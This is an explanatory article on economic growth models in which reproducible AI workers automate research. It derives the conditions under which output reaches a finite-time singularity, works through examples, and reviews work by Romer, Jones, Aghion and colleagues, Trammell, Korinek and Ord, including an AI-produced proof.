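# Finite-time singularities in growth models with reproducible AI researchers

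## What the models assume about workers and ideas

A growth model is a small set of equations describing how an economy's output changes over time. In most such models output per person ends up growing at a steady rate, which is roughly what rich countries have experienced for more than a century. In some models, though, output becomes infinite at a finite date. The mechanism is a loop. Output buys AI workers, meaning units of computing capital, with their software, that do tasks a person would otherwise do. AI workers produce new ideas, ideas make the whole economy more productive, and the additional output buys more AI workers. For some parameter values growth speeds up so fast that the equations have no solution beyond a certain date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. (Economists generally take the infinity as the point where the model stops applying, and not as a forecast.)

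Most of the assumptions in these models are decades old, and economists combined them to explain ordinary growth. The new assumption is that AI can also do research.

### Rival and nonrival inputs

The theory of growth through ideas rests on the distinction between rival and nonrival inputs, which Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) made central to the field. An input is rival if one producer's use of it rules out use by another, as with a lathe or an hour of a surgeon's time. A nonrival idea is knowledge that any number of producers can use at once without using it up, such as a chemical formula or a blueprint. Human skills are rival even though they are a kind of knowledge, because a person who can add can only be in one place at a time. Teaching a second person to add also costs as much as teaching the first, whereas copying a blueprint costs very little compared with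 drawing it up.

In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers, who make 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. This illustrates the replication argument, which says that doubling all the rival inputs, with the same ideas, doubles output. If the firm had also doubled its design effort to 20,000 hours and come up with a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory and workers could make, two factories would yield three times the original storage capacity. The factor of three comes from Romer's choice of numbers, but as long as better designs have any value, doubling ideas and rival inputs together more than doubles output, a property economists call increasing returns to scale.

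Charles Jones explains in the survey *Paul Romer* (2019) why this matters for living standards. One more computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet did so for any number of workers. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not the stock per person.

If an economy's output doubled and it could spend the proceeds on doubling every rival input, any improvement in its ideas in the meantime would make output more than double. The next round would start from a higher base, and growth could run away. But labor is a rival input, and as Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, it does not accumulate with output as capital does. Machines are an accumulable factor, meaning an input whose stock an economy can increase by investing output, but doubling an economy's income today does not double its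 number of workers.

### The three equations

The models put this into three equations, for goods, capital and ideas:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

dK/dt = sY − δK

dA/dt = θ R^λ A^(1−β)

In the goods equation, Y is output, K the stock of capital, L the number of workers and A the level of technology, or stock of ideas. The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent; a third is a common value. In line with the replication argument, doubling both K and L doubles Y for any α, and doubling A as well quadruples Y.

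The capital equation adds investment, which is a share s of output, and subtracts the fraction δ of existing capital that wears out each year. Investment alone cannot sustain growth. With α at one third, doubling the machines while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 26 percent but doubles the cost of replacing worn-out machines. Without new ideas, capital per worker therefore eventually stops rising.

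New ideas come from the third equation, the ideas production function. R is research input, for now the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ measures the returns to parallel research: 1 percent more researchers at one time yields λ percent more ideas at that time. It is usually at most 1, since people working side by side duplicate some of each other's work. The parameter β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing the equation by A makes its role clearer, because the growth rate of technology is then

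g_A = θ R^λ / A^β

and with a positive β a given research effort produces slower proportional progress the more advanced technology already is.

In Romer's original model β was zero, so a constant number of researchers produced a constant growth rate, and a growing population would make the growth rate rise forever. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that models of this type tie the growth rate to the scale of research, but in industrialized economies research effort had grown enormously while growth rates had not. Jones modified the model so that ideas get harder to find.

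Once β is positive, the long-run growth rate follows in a few steps. For g_A to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction above must grow at the same rate. If a fixed share of the population does research and the population grows at rate n, then R^λ grows at rate λn. The bottom, A^β, grows at β times g_A. Setting the two equal gives

g_A = λn/β

Growth theorists call a model semi-endogenous when growth comes from deliberate research inside the model but its long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) describes this long-run rate as the product of the degree of increasing returns and the growth rate of research effort.

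If, in round numbers, the population grows at 2 percent a year, λ is 0.75 and β is 1.5, technology grows at 1 percent a year. (Measured values for the whole economy are less favorable to growth.) Output per person grows faster than technology because better technology raises output, part of the extra output becomes capital, and the capital raises output again. Each round adds α times as much as the previous one, so the total multiplier is 1/(1−α). If α is one third, the multiplier is 1.5 and output per person grows at 1.5 percent a year.

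If the population in this example stopped growing, technology would go on improving, but its growth rate would fall from 1 percent to 0.4 percent within a century and keep falling towards zero, because each proportional improvement takes more research than the last. Jones acknowledges that the link between population growth and income growth is controversial. It does not hold country by country, because ideas cross borders and Luxembourg, for example, can use German inventions.

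### Replacing researchers with AI workers

If AI workers do the research, R in the ideas equation becomes a count of machines, which the economy can buy, rather than a count of people. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) set the yearly addition to the stock of AI workers equal to the money invested in them divided by the cost of one, minus those that wear out. They put the cost of one at about $15,000, based on hardware prices at the time and a rough estimate of the computation a human brain performs. At that price, a trillion dollars buys about 67 million AI workers, equal to about 40% of the US labor force of about 165 million. Trammell and Korinek make a similar calculation for early 2026 and find that the existing stock of Nvidia's AI chips could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That computing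 stock had been doubling about every ten months. Both calculations use the same estimate of the brain's computation, which could be well off, and both assume software as capable and efficient as the brain.

Unlike a person, an AI worker also has both a rival and a nonrival part, in Romer's terms. The hardware is rival, but the trained software is nonrival, so its skills need to be developed only once. A laboratory could therefore add researchers without educating each one separately or accepting less able recruits as the profession expands. Trammell and Korinek note that it could run more copies of its best model.

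Steady growth requires technology to grow at λ/β times the growth rate of research input. With human researchers, research input grows at the population growth rate, n. With AI workers, it grows at the same rate as capital, which depends on output and therefore on technology. The growth of technology then depends on technology itself, and population growth alone no longer determines it. Output reaches infinity at a finite date only if this feedback is strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which in these models means that the feedback strength, γ, exceeds 1.

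When AI workers have taken over only part of research, R^λ becomes K^ξ S^(λ−ξ), where capital K represents the AI workers and S is the number of human researchers. The exponent ξ measures how much research depends on capital, from zero when people do all of it to λ when AI workers do. Investment affects only the capital factor, K^ξ.

### Tasks, automation and substitution

The usual explanation of where exponents such as α and ξ come from, and why AI would change them, is a model by the economist Joseph Zeira, which Aghion, Jones and Jones take as their starting point in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Production consists of many tasks. People do a task until someone works out how to automate it, after which a unit of capital can do what a unit of labor did. Suppose there are twelve tasks of equal weight and machines do four of them. If the economy divides its capital and labor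 efficiently across the tasks, total output is A K^α L^(1−α), up to a constant, with α equal to 4/12. Automation raises this capital exponent, so automating four more tasks would bring α to 8/12.

Automation directly raises growth through the multiplier 1/(1−α), where α is the share of tasks that machines do. If technology keeps improving by 1 percent a year, output per person grows at 1.5 percent when machines do four of the twelve tasks, 3 percent when they do eight, and 12 percent when they do eleven. When they do all twelve, the multiplier is infinite and growth no longer has a steady rate.

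Zeira's version implies that growth rates and the share of income going to owners of capital should have climbed throughout the two centuries in which machines have been taking over tasks. But as Aghion and colleagues point out, both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. One way to reconcile the model with the record is to suppose that people invent new tasks as fast as they automate old ones. Aghion and colleagues prefer to change the assumption, implicit in the formula A K^α L^(1−α), about how well one input can substitute for another.

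Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which equals exactly 1 in the formula above. If one unit of capital and one of labor, weighted equally, produce one unit of output, and capital then rises to 99 units while labor stays at one, the new output depends on the elasticity. Output rises to nearly 10 if the elasticity is 1, to about 30 if it is 2, and to 1.98 if it is one half. In the last case, output cannot exceed 2 however much capital is added. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, and adding more of the plentiful one raises output less and less. If tasks relate to one another in this way, the few that still need people can limit total output, however cheap the automated ones become.

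When the elasticity of substitution between two inputs is above 1, production can continue without the scarce one. Aghion and colleagues observe that if this held in research, ordinary capital accumulation would drive incomes to infinity under fairly general conditions, without further automation. Because this has not happened, they take an elasticity below 1 as the natural case. The estimates that Trammell and Korinek rely on also put today's elasticity between capital and labor in goods production at no more than 1, but an AI system able to do everything a worker does would raise it above 1.

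### Three kinds of faster growth

A rise in annual growth from 1.5 to 12 percent would transform an economy, but at a constant 12 percent, output would still be finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two further possibilities. In what they call Type I, growth rates rise without limit but are finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

Their example of Type I is an economy in which machines do every task in goods production and technology improves at a fixed rate g set outside the model. Production no longer requires labor, so output equals technology, A, times capital, K. If capital does not wear out, output grows at the rate g + sA, where s is the saving rate, so the growth rate rises with technology. With a saving rate of 20 percent, g at 2 percent and A starting at 0.25, the economy grows at 7 percent a year at first, 12 percent after 35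 years and 22 percent after 70. This growth is double-exponential, but output remains finite at every date.

Type II requires a stronger condition. The growth rate must rise with the level so steeply that successive doublings take less and less time and infinitely many of them fit into a finite span. Trammell and Korinek call this hyperbolic growth, and the term "finite-time singularity" refers to this case. Popular writing about a technological singularity mixes up the types. According to Aghion and colleagues, the writer Vernor Vinge appears to have predicted a Type II event and the inventor Ray Kurzweil a Type I event.

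The phrase "explosive growth" is even more ambiguous. Aghion and colleagues use it for incomes that become infinite in finite time. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, use it for any growth faster than exponential, which includes both types. Erdil and Besiroglu use it for growth about ten times today's rate, or more exactly for a year in which world output exceeds its previous maximum by 30 percent, a wording that excludes recoveries from a disaster. Growth can meet their definition without meeting the other two. One of their own models, with no technological progress and constant returns to scale, has steady growth of 30 percent a year when AI workers cost $15,000 each and the saving rate is about 20 percent. Conversely, a model whose output becomes infinite three centuries from now can have growth of 2 percent today,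 which is not explosive by their definition.

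## How a quantity can become infinite at a finite date

A single equation is enough to produce a singularity:

dA/dt = c A^(1+ε)

Here A can be technology, output or anything else that grows, and c is a positive constant. The exponent ε (epsilon) sets how the growth rate responds to the level, which is easier to see after dividing by A. The growth rate is then

g = c A^ε

If ε is 0.5, the growth rate doubles whenever A quadruples. If ε is zero the growth rate never changes, and if ε is negative growth slows as A rises. The ideas production function with a fixed number of researchers is an equation of this kind, with ε equal to −β. Once ideas also pay for more research, ε stands for the balance between that feedback and the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and it can be positive. (In a whole economy technology and capital drive each other, so there are two equations to solve instead of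 one.)

### Solving the equation

The trick is to follow A^(−ε) instead of A. By the chain rule, A^(−ε) changes at the rate −ε A^(−ε−1) times dA/dt. Putting c A^(1+ε) in place of dA/dt cancels every power of A and leaves −εc, which is a constant. So A^(−ε) moves along a straight line:

A^(−ε) = A0^(−ε) − εct

where A0 is the level at the start. Multiplying both sides by A0^ε, and writing g0 for the initial growth rate c A0^ε, gives

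(A/A0)^(−ε) = 1 − ε g0 t

If ε is negative, the right-hand side rises forever, and so does A, but A's growth rate keeps falling. In the earlier example, where the population stops growing and ε is −1.5, technology takes 122 years to double and another 345 years to double again.

If ε is zero, both sides of the formula equal 1, so it does not determine A. The original equation becomes dA/dt = cA, whose solution is exponential growth, A = A0 e^(ct), with a constant doubling time.

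If ε is positive, the left-hand side shrinks as A grows, and it could reach zero only if A were infinite. The right-hand side is a straight line sloping down from 1, and a straight line that slopes down does reach zero. It does so at the date

t* = 1/(ε g0)

Solving for A itself gives A = A0 (1 − ε g0 t)^(−1/ε). When ε = 1, the graph is a hyperbola, hence the name hyperbolic growth. Aghion and colleagues derive the same date for c = 1.

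The date depends only on ε and the initial growth rate. The units of A cancel, so calculating the date doesn't require an absolute measure of technology.

### Ten years and a hundred years

Suppose A grows at 20 percent a year at the start and ε is 0.5. The singularity is then 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10 years away, and the solution is A = A0/(1 − 0.1t)². (Growth rates here are instantaneous, so a constant 20 percent means a doubling every 3.47 years.) The first doubling takes 2.93 years. By then the growth rate has risen by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41, so the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long, or 2.07 years, and the one after that takes 1.46 years. The doubling times form a geometric series that sums to 2.93/(1 − 0.707) = 10 years, so A doubles infinitely many times within the decade.

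Most of the growth in A comes just before the singularity in year 10. After five years A has only quadrupled, and it is growing at 40 percent a year. After nine years it is 100 times its initial level, and it reaches a million times that level less than four days before the singularity. The formula also gives finite values for dates after year 10, but no path that starts at A0 reaches them.

With initial growth of 2 percent and the same ε, the singularity is 100 years away. For a long time nothing looks unusual. After 20 years the growth rate has risen to 2.5 percent, and A is about 5 percent higher than it would be under steady 2 percent growth, a gap that one bad recession could hide. The growth rate reaches 4 percent after 50 years and 20 percent after 90. Growth over the last ten years then follows the ten-year example exactly, because the time left always equals 1/(εg), where g is the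 current growth rate.

Random shocks make such a path even harder to recognize. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, simulated the equation with ε at 1 and random fluctuations that grew with A. Without the fluctuations, the explosion came after 25 periods. With them, it came after about 26 periods in one run, 85 in another and 180 in a third, and in some runs it still hadn't happened after 200. When the fluctuations were large enough, the hyperbolic paths looked exponential.

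Halving either ε or the growth rate doubles the wait. The growth rate is fairly easy to measure, but ε usually has to come from theory or noisy estimates. Kendiukhov's main calculation, for example, measures AI by processor performance, which had been doubling every 18 months, and assumes that AI takes over its own engineering once it matches human intelligence. With ε at 1, the singularity comes 2.16 years after that takeover, around 2030, which Kendiukhov treats as a lower bound. A tenfold error in the initial gap between human and machine intelligence would move the date by less than five years. But at the same growth rate, an ε of 0.5 would lengthen the 2.16 years to 4.3, and an ε of 0.1 would lengthen them to nearly 22.

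The problem gets worse when ε is near zero. At 2 percent growth, the singularity is 333 years away if ε is 0.15 and 1,000 years away if ε is 0.05, and there is no singularity if ε is −0.05. An estimate of 0.05 ± 0.1 is compatible with all three outcomes.

### A test for any equation

The power A^(1+ε) is only one possible relation between the level of A and its speed. For a general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is positive everywhere from A0 upwards, a small climb from A to A + dA takes dA/f(A) years. The whole climb to infinity therefore takes

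t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity

and there is a singularity exactly when this integral is finite. For the power law it comes to 1/(ε g0), as before. *On Singularities in Cosmic Inflation* (2015), which applies the test to models of the early universe, traces it to work that the mathematician W. F. Osgood published in 1898.

*Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017) gives two rougher checks that often make the integral unnecessary. A singularity can occur only if the growth rate, f(A)/A, rises without limit as A does. A singularity is certain if f(A) eventually grows at least as fast as A raised to some power greater than 1. Some functions pass the first check but not the second, and those still require the integral.

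### Growth between exponential and singular

A quantity can outgrow every exponential and still be finite at every date. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), a paper about AI systems that improve their successors, shows this with a quantity A that grows at the rate A log A. Ord uses A for AI capability, but the mathematics is the same for technology or output.

The equation is dA/dt = kA log A, so the growth rate is k log A. Each doubling of A adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas under a power law with positive ε it multiplies the rate by a fixed factor. With k at 0.1 and natural logarithms, the added amount is 6.9 percentage points, and after many doublings the nth one takes roughly 10/n years. The total time is then roughly ten times the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. That sum grows without limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed one half,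 as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore take infinitely long, even though each is shorter than the last. The result is double-exponential growth, as in Aghion and colleagues' Type I example.

This path starts with log A equal to 2 so that it initially matches the ten-year example. Growth begins at 20 percent, and a 1 percent rise in A at first raises the growth rate by half a percent, as it does when ε is 0.5. The table gives A as a multiple of its initial level.

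| Year | Constant 20% growth | A log A | Power law, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 1.82 | 2.01 | 2.04 |
| 5 | 2.72 | 3.66 | 4.00 |
| 9 | 6.05 | 18.5 | 100 |
| 10 | 7.39 | 31 | infinite |
| 20 | 55 | about 354,000 | no value |

After three years the two accelerating paths differ by little more than 1 percent, which is smaller than the error in most economic statistics. By year ten, one path has reached 31 and the other has become infinite.

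Ord gives an infinite family of functions that, like A log A, produce no singularity. The family begins with A log A log(log A), and each function grows faster than the one before. But squaring the logarithm is enough to bring the singularity back. With A (log A)², the nth doubling takes a time proportional to 1/n², and these times have a finite sum.

Power-law models leave out growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. In these models, growth is faster than exponential only if ε is positive, and any positive ε produces a singularity, so anyone who uses only power laws will treat evidence of acceleration as evidence of a singularity. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow faster than any exponential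 but remain finite at every date.

### How much depends on the power law

Economists call steady exponential growth a knife-edge case because it needs ε to be exactly zero. Ord argues that growth like A log A seems even less likely only to someone who has already assumed a power law and is asking about the exponent. That conclusion, Ord says, depends mostly on the choice of functional form. Someone unsure of the form would give A log A some probability of its own. Ord also suggests how such growth could arise. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another, their total contribution is proportional to A log A.

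Economists usually model the ideas production function as a power law, and not only for convenience. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), who survey methods for fitting this form in *Estimating Idea Production*, consider it appropriate wherever exponential growth in research input should eventually lead to exponential growth in productivity. The modern record roughly fits that pattern, and researchers have used the same form for computer hardware, farming and medicine.

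This is weaker support for a power law than it seems. If the ideas production function is multiplied by log A, exponentially growing research input still leads, in the long run, to exponential growth at the same rate, so the criterion does not exclude the logarithm. The data can't do much to exclude it either. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research input fits the record significantly better than assuming that research input has no effect. Data that leave λ in doubt are unlikely to reveal a slowly changing logarithm. The exponents are also uncertain: *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates from older studies in which the exponent on existing ideas ranges from 0.02 to 1.44. With a fixed number of researchers, any value above 1 would mean a singularity even without AI.

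Still, Ord's middle class matters less for these models than the table may suggest, because a logarithmic factor affects whether there is a singularity only if the power is exactly 1. With A^1.1 there is a singularity whether one multiplies by log A, divides by it or leaves it out, and with A^0.9 there is none in any of these cases. A logarithmic factor therefore cannot prevent a singularity in a model whose exponent stays clearly above 1. Ord concedes that the middle class is narrow and that duplicated research or harder ideas could easily push growth out of it, and puts more weight on a separate argument about how long each trip round the feedback loop takes.

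A more serious problem is that the exponent may change. On the A log A path, the response of the growth rate to a 1 percent rise in A falls from 0.5 percent at the start to 0.18 percent after ten years. The integral runs to infinity, but measurements cover only a finite range, and Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the functional form they can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. Measurements are still evidence, because a singular path is more plausible if ε has been positive and steady over a long range, and less plausible if it keeps falling.

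The economists Hakenes and Irmen, in *On the Long-Run Evolution of Technological Knowledge* (2005), question extending a power law this far. They follow Robert Solow in rejecting any equation that makes knowledge infinite in finite time, which rules out every positive ε. They also require that knowledge approach zero only in the infinitely distant past, which rules out every negative ε. If ε is −0.5 and technology grows by 2 percent a year today, the equation puts technology at zero exactly 100 years ago, a mirror image of the 100-year singularity. Only an ε of exactly zero passes both tests. Adding steady population growth, as Jones does, helps only for one particular starting level of knowledge. The ordinary equation with β positive therefore also breaks down when extended into the past, yet economists still use it over periods of decades. On this view, a positive ε is no stranger than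 a negative one, but neither should be trusted much far outside the data.

The factor R^λ may be unrealistic for AI researchers, because it implies that technology can advance arbitrarily fast given enough researchers at one time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and some of these steps must wait for others. Trammell therefore caps useful research input at the amount that current methods for dividing and recombining the work can absorb, and lets research raise the cap. If the cap rises at least as fast as research input, the usual result stands. If it rises more slowly than research input but faster than technology,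 the explosion still happens, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Past growth rates alone are not enough to distinguish these cases because, in Trammell's view, a shortage of researchers has usually held research back more than difficulty in coordinating them. Trammell instead suggests an experiment in which larger and larger groups of AI agents work on the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time, to find the size at which the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

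## The feedback loop between AI workers and ideas

In the simplest closed loop that Aghion and colleagues consider, AI workers do all the research and people make all the goods:

Y = AL

dK/dt = sY − δK

dA/dt = K A^(1−β)

K is the stock of AI workers, L is constant and λ is 1, so doubling the number of AI workers doubles the flow of ideas. Aghion and colleagues write φ for the exponent 1−β and find a singularity when φ is positive (β below 1).

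To see where that limit comes from, suppose technology doubles. Output then doubles, and in time so does the stock of AI workers that output pays for. Twice as many AI workers would double the growth rate of technology, but ideas are now harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Together, these effects multiply the growth rate by 2^(1−β). It rises by 41 percent if β is 0.5, stays the same if β is 1, and falls by 29 percent if β is 1.5. If AI workers duplicate some of each other's work, so that λ is below 1, the factor is 2^(λ−β). Trammell and Korinek therefore require λ to be greater than β, or equivalently, r to be greater than 1.

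This argument assumes that the stock of AI workers keeps pace with technology. During an explosion it doesn't, because an economy needs time to build them. Aghion and colleagues get round the problem by multiplying two growth rates. Without depreciation, and in units that make sL equal to 1, technology grows at the rate K/A^β and capital at the rate A/K, so K cancels from the product:

g_A × g_K = A^(1−β)

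Technology eventually grows faster than capital. If the two grew at the same rate, A/K would stay constant, and so would the growth rate of capital. But K/A^β, the growth rate of technology, would keep rising, so the two rates could not stay equal. Because g_A is the larger rate, its square is larger than the product of the two rates, and g_A itself is larger than A^((1−β)/2). When β is below 1, this exponent is positive, which is enough for a singularity. The exponent is only half the 1−β that the doubling argument implies, so the lag in building AI workers slows the explosion but does not prevent it.

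### Machines in both sectors

In reality machines also help to make goods, and people may go on doing part of the research. Aghion and colleagues' third example allows for both. If the numbers of workers and human researchers are constant, their contributions only affect the constants, and without depreciation the system is

dK/dt = sAK^α

dA/dt = K^ξ A^(1−β)

Trammell and Korinek give a short argument for when this system explodes. Suppose capital stays proportional to output, as it roughly does in ordinary growth. Then K is proportional to AK^α, so K^(1−α) is proportional to A, and K is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Putting this into the ideas equation and dividing by A gives

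g_A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive, which requires ξ/(1−α) to be larger than β. Dividing both sides by β turns this into the condition

γ = ξ/[(1−α)β] > 1

A 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises capital by 1/(1−α) percent, the same multiplier that links technology to output per person in ordinary growth. A 1 percent rise in capital eventually raises technology by ξ/β percent. Multiplying the two gives γ, the gain of the loop, which is the further percentage improvement in technology that the original 1 percent produces after one pass around the loop. If γ is 0.5, the further improvements are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 percent and so on, which add up to another 1 percent. If γ is 2, they are 2, 4, 8 percent and so on, and the sum has no limit.

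A singularity requires a gain above 1, and infinitely many trips round the loop must also fit into a finite time. These equations allow that because output becomes AI workers at once and AI workers immediately add to the flow of ideas. Ord points out that if each trip took a fixed minimum time, growth could still be faster than any exponential but could not become infinite at a finite date.

When AI workers do all the research, ξ equals λ and the condition simplifies to r > 1−α. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the equivalent r + α > 1 from a slightly different model, in which research depends on each year's spending rather than on an accumulated stock of machines. Using capital to produce goods therefore lowers the threshold for r from 1, when people alone make the goods, to two thirds, when α has its common value of one third.

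A singularity doesn't require machines to do every task in either sector. If machines do the same share of tasks in both, and λ and β take their earlier illustrative values of 0.75 and 1.5, then γ is 0.25 when machines do a third of the tasks, exactly 1 when they do two thirds, and 4.5 when they do nine tenths. Aghion and colleagues describe this as a singularity without complete automation. It depends on an elasticity of substitution between tasks of exactly 1. With a lower elasticity, a singularity in their model requires machines to do every task.

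This example holds the shares of automated tasks fixed. Trammell (2023), in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, a review of the chapter, considers this incomplete because automation is presumably itself a result of technological progress. If better technology automates more tasks, α and ξ rise, and γ can start below 1 and later exceed it. Trammell notes that when technological progress drives the automation of research, growth can become explosive for some parameter values.

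### The proof

The short argument has the same weakness as the doubling argument, because capital does not stay proportional to output when growth accelerates. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, published a proof by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro that avoids the assumption. It starts by replacing capital and technology with powers of themselves:

k = K^(1−α) and a = A^β

By the chain rule, dk/dt is (1−α)K^(−α) times dK/dt, and the factor K^(−α) cancels the K^α in the capital equation. In the same way, da/dt is βA^(β−1) times dA/dt, which cancels the A^(1−β) in the ideas equation. What remains is

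dk/dt = (1−α)s a^(1/β)

da/dt = β k^(ξ/(1−α))

After this substitution, each variable's rate of change depends only on the other variable. Mathematicians use the same substitution on Bernoulli equations, in which a variable's rate of change depends on a power of the variable itself. With n = 1/β and m = ξ/(1−α), the product mn equals γ.

Dividing the first equation by the second eliminates time:

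dk/da = c a^n/k^m

where c is (1−α)s/β. Multiplying both sides by k^m and integrating gives

k^(m+1)/(m+1) = c a^(n+1)/(n+1) + constant

Since k never falls, a rises at least at a steady pace and passes every finite level sooner or later. As it does, the constant becomes negligible, and k approaches a fixed multiple of a^((n+1)/(m+1)). Putting this into the equation for da/dt leaves a single equation in a:

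da/dt ∝ a^(m(n+1)/(m+1))

By the integral test, which Ord calls the blow-up condition, there is a singularity exactly when the exponent is above 1, which means m(n+1) > m+1. Subtracting m from both sides gives mn > 1, and mn is γ. Capital becomes infinite at the same time as technology because each is eventually proportional to a power of the other. GPT-5.2 Pro took a longer route to the relation between k and a, differentiating da/dt a second time, but used the same change of variables and final test.

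### Growth rates near the singularity

Aghion and colleagues illustrate their condition with α, ξ and β all set to one half, which makes γ equal to 2. K and A then approach infinity as t approaches T, the date of the singularity, with K proportional to (T−t)^(−p) and A to (T−t)^(−q). Matching exponents gives p and q.

Taking the derivative of (T−t)^(−p) turns the exponent into −(p+1). In the capital equation, dK/dt has to match A K^(1/2), and in the ideas equation dA/dt has to match K^(1/2) A^(1/2). So

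p + 1 = q + p/2

q + 1 = p/2 + q/2

The first line gives q = p/2 + 1 and the second gives q = p − 2, so p = 6 and q = 4. Capital grows as (T−t)^(−6) and ideas as (T−t)^(−4). Output is A K^(1/2), so it grows as (T−t)^(−4−3) = (T−t)^(−7). This agrees with the capital equation, in which dK/dt is a constant share of output, because the derivative of (T−t)^(−6) is also proportional to (T−t)^(−7).

The growth rate of each quantity is its exponent divided by the time left:

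| Years before the singularity | Growth of ideas | Growth of capital | Growth of output | Level of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 6% | 7% | 1 |
| 50 | 8% | 12% | 14% | 128 |
| 10 | 40% | 60% | 70% | 10 million |
| 1 | 400% | 600% | 700% | 100 trillion |

An economy on this path whose output grew at 2 percent a year would be 350 years from its singularity.

For other parameter values the same matching gives

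p = (1+β)/[ξ − (1−α)β]

q = (1−α+ξ)/[ξ − (1−α)β]

The denominator is positive exactly when γ is above 1. As γ falls towards 1, the denominator shrinks and the exponents become very large, so the path looks more and more like ordinary exponential growth. If β rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while α and ξ stay at 0.5, γ falls to 1.11 and the exponent on output rises from 7 to 39. At 2 percent growth, the singularity is then 1,950 years away. A γ slightly above 1 is therefore very weak evidence that anything dramatic will happen soon.

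The exponents also show that the short argument overstates how quickly growth accelerates. With all three parameters at one half, it implies that the growth rate of technology rises as A^(1/2), but the actual rate rises as A^(1/4). At 4 percent growth in technology, the short argument would put the singularity 50 years away instead of 100. The difference arises because capital falls behind output. Without depreciation, the ratio of capital to output equals the saving rate divided by the growth rate of capital. At a saving rate of 20 percent, capital is worth 3.3 years of output when it grows at 6 percent a year, but only four months of output when it grows at 60 percent. The short argument still gives the right threshold, because growth is steady when γ is exactly 1, so capital stays proportional to output.

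### An error in the original proof

The 2019 chapter was right about the threshold, but its proof for the general case was wrong. Aghion and colleagues tried to extend the trick of multiplying the two growth rates, but K no longer cancels from the product, so they used a chain of inequalities to replace one variable with the other. They concluded that the growth rate of the faster variable rises at least as fast as that variable raised to the power (γ−1)/2. With all three parameters at one half, capital is the faster variable, so its growth rate would have to rise at least as fast as K^(1/2). But capital's growth rate is 6/(T−t), which rises only as K^(1/6).

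Philip Trammell found the mistake and supplied a correct proof. On a corrected copy of the chapter, Jones has marked the last step as wrong and credited Trammell. The error was one of several. When Trammell reviewed the chapter for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, five mistakes had already been corrected in one author's online copy, and he found five more. None of them overturned the main conclusions, but Trammell said they make it harder to trust any result one hasn't checked. The Unjournal published the review in March 2023, and the chapter's authors replied that they agreed with all its points.

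Jones was glad that the correct proof was not trivial, but suspected that a cleaner one existed and used the problem to test AI models. GPT-5.2 Pro passed the test on December 13, 2025, using the change of variables. Jones's prompt had set out the growth model, defined γ and stated that a singularity occurs when γ is above 1, so the AI had to prove and explain this condition but not discover it. Jones called the answer elegant and wished to have thought of it in 2017.

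### When the feedback is weaker

If γ is exactly 1, the exponent in the equation for a is also 1, and growth is exponential. Unlike in ordinary semi-endogenous growth, growth continues at a constant rate without population growth, and a higher saving rate raises the growth rate permanently. With α and ξ at one half and β at 1, for example, the growth rate is proportional to the square root of the saving rate, so quadrupling the saving rate would double the growth rate.

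If γ is below 1, technology and capital still rise without limit, but their growth rates fall towards zero. Trammell and Korinek describe this as growth in proportion to a power of time. If α = ξ = 0.5 and β = 2, then γ = 0.5, and technology eventually rises in proportion to t², so its growth rate after t years is about 2/t.

Even a weak loop amplifies growth from other sources. In Trammell and Korinek's example, people make the goods, λ/β is one third and the population grows at the rate n. With human researchers, technology grows at n/3. After AI workers take over research, their number grows with output, which depends on both technology and population. Technology's long-run growth rate then rises to n/2. In general, the loop multiplies growth by 1/(1−γ), which is 1.5 here because γ is one third. If the population grew at 1 percent a year, technology growth would rise from 0.33 to 0.5 percent,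 though it could be temporarily faster while the economy builds up its stock of AI workers.

### When machines make all the goods

If machines do every task in goods production, α is 1 and the formula for γ divides by zero. The variable k is no help either, since K^0 is always 1. Dividing one equation by the other still works, though, and shows that K^ξ eventually becomes proportional to A^(1+β). Putting this into the ideas equation gives

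dA/dt ∝ A^(1+β) A^(1−β) = A²

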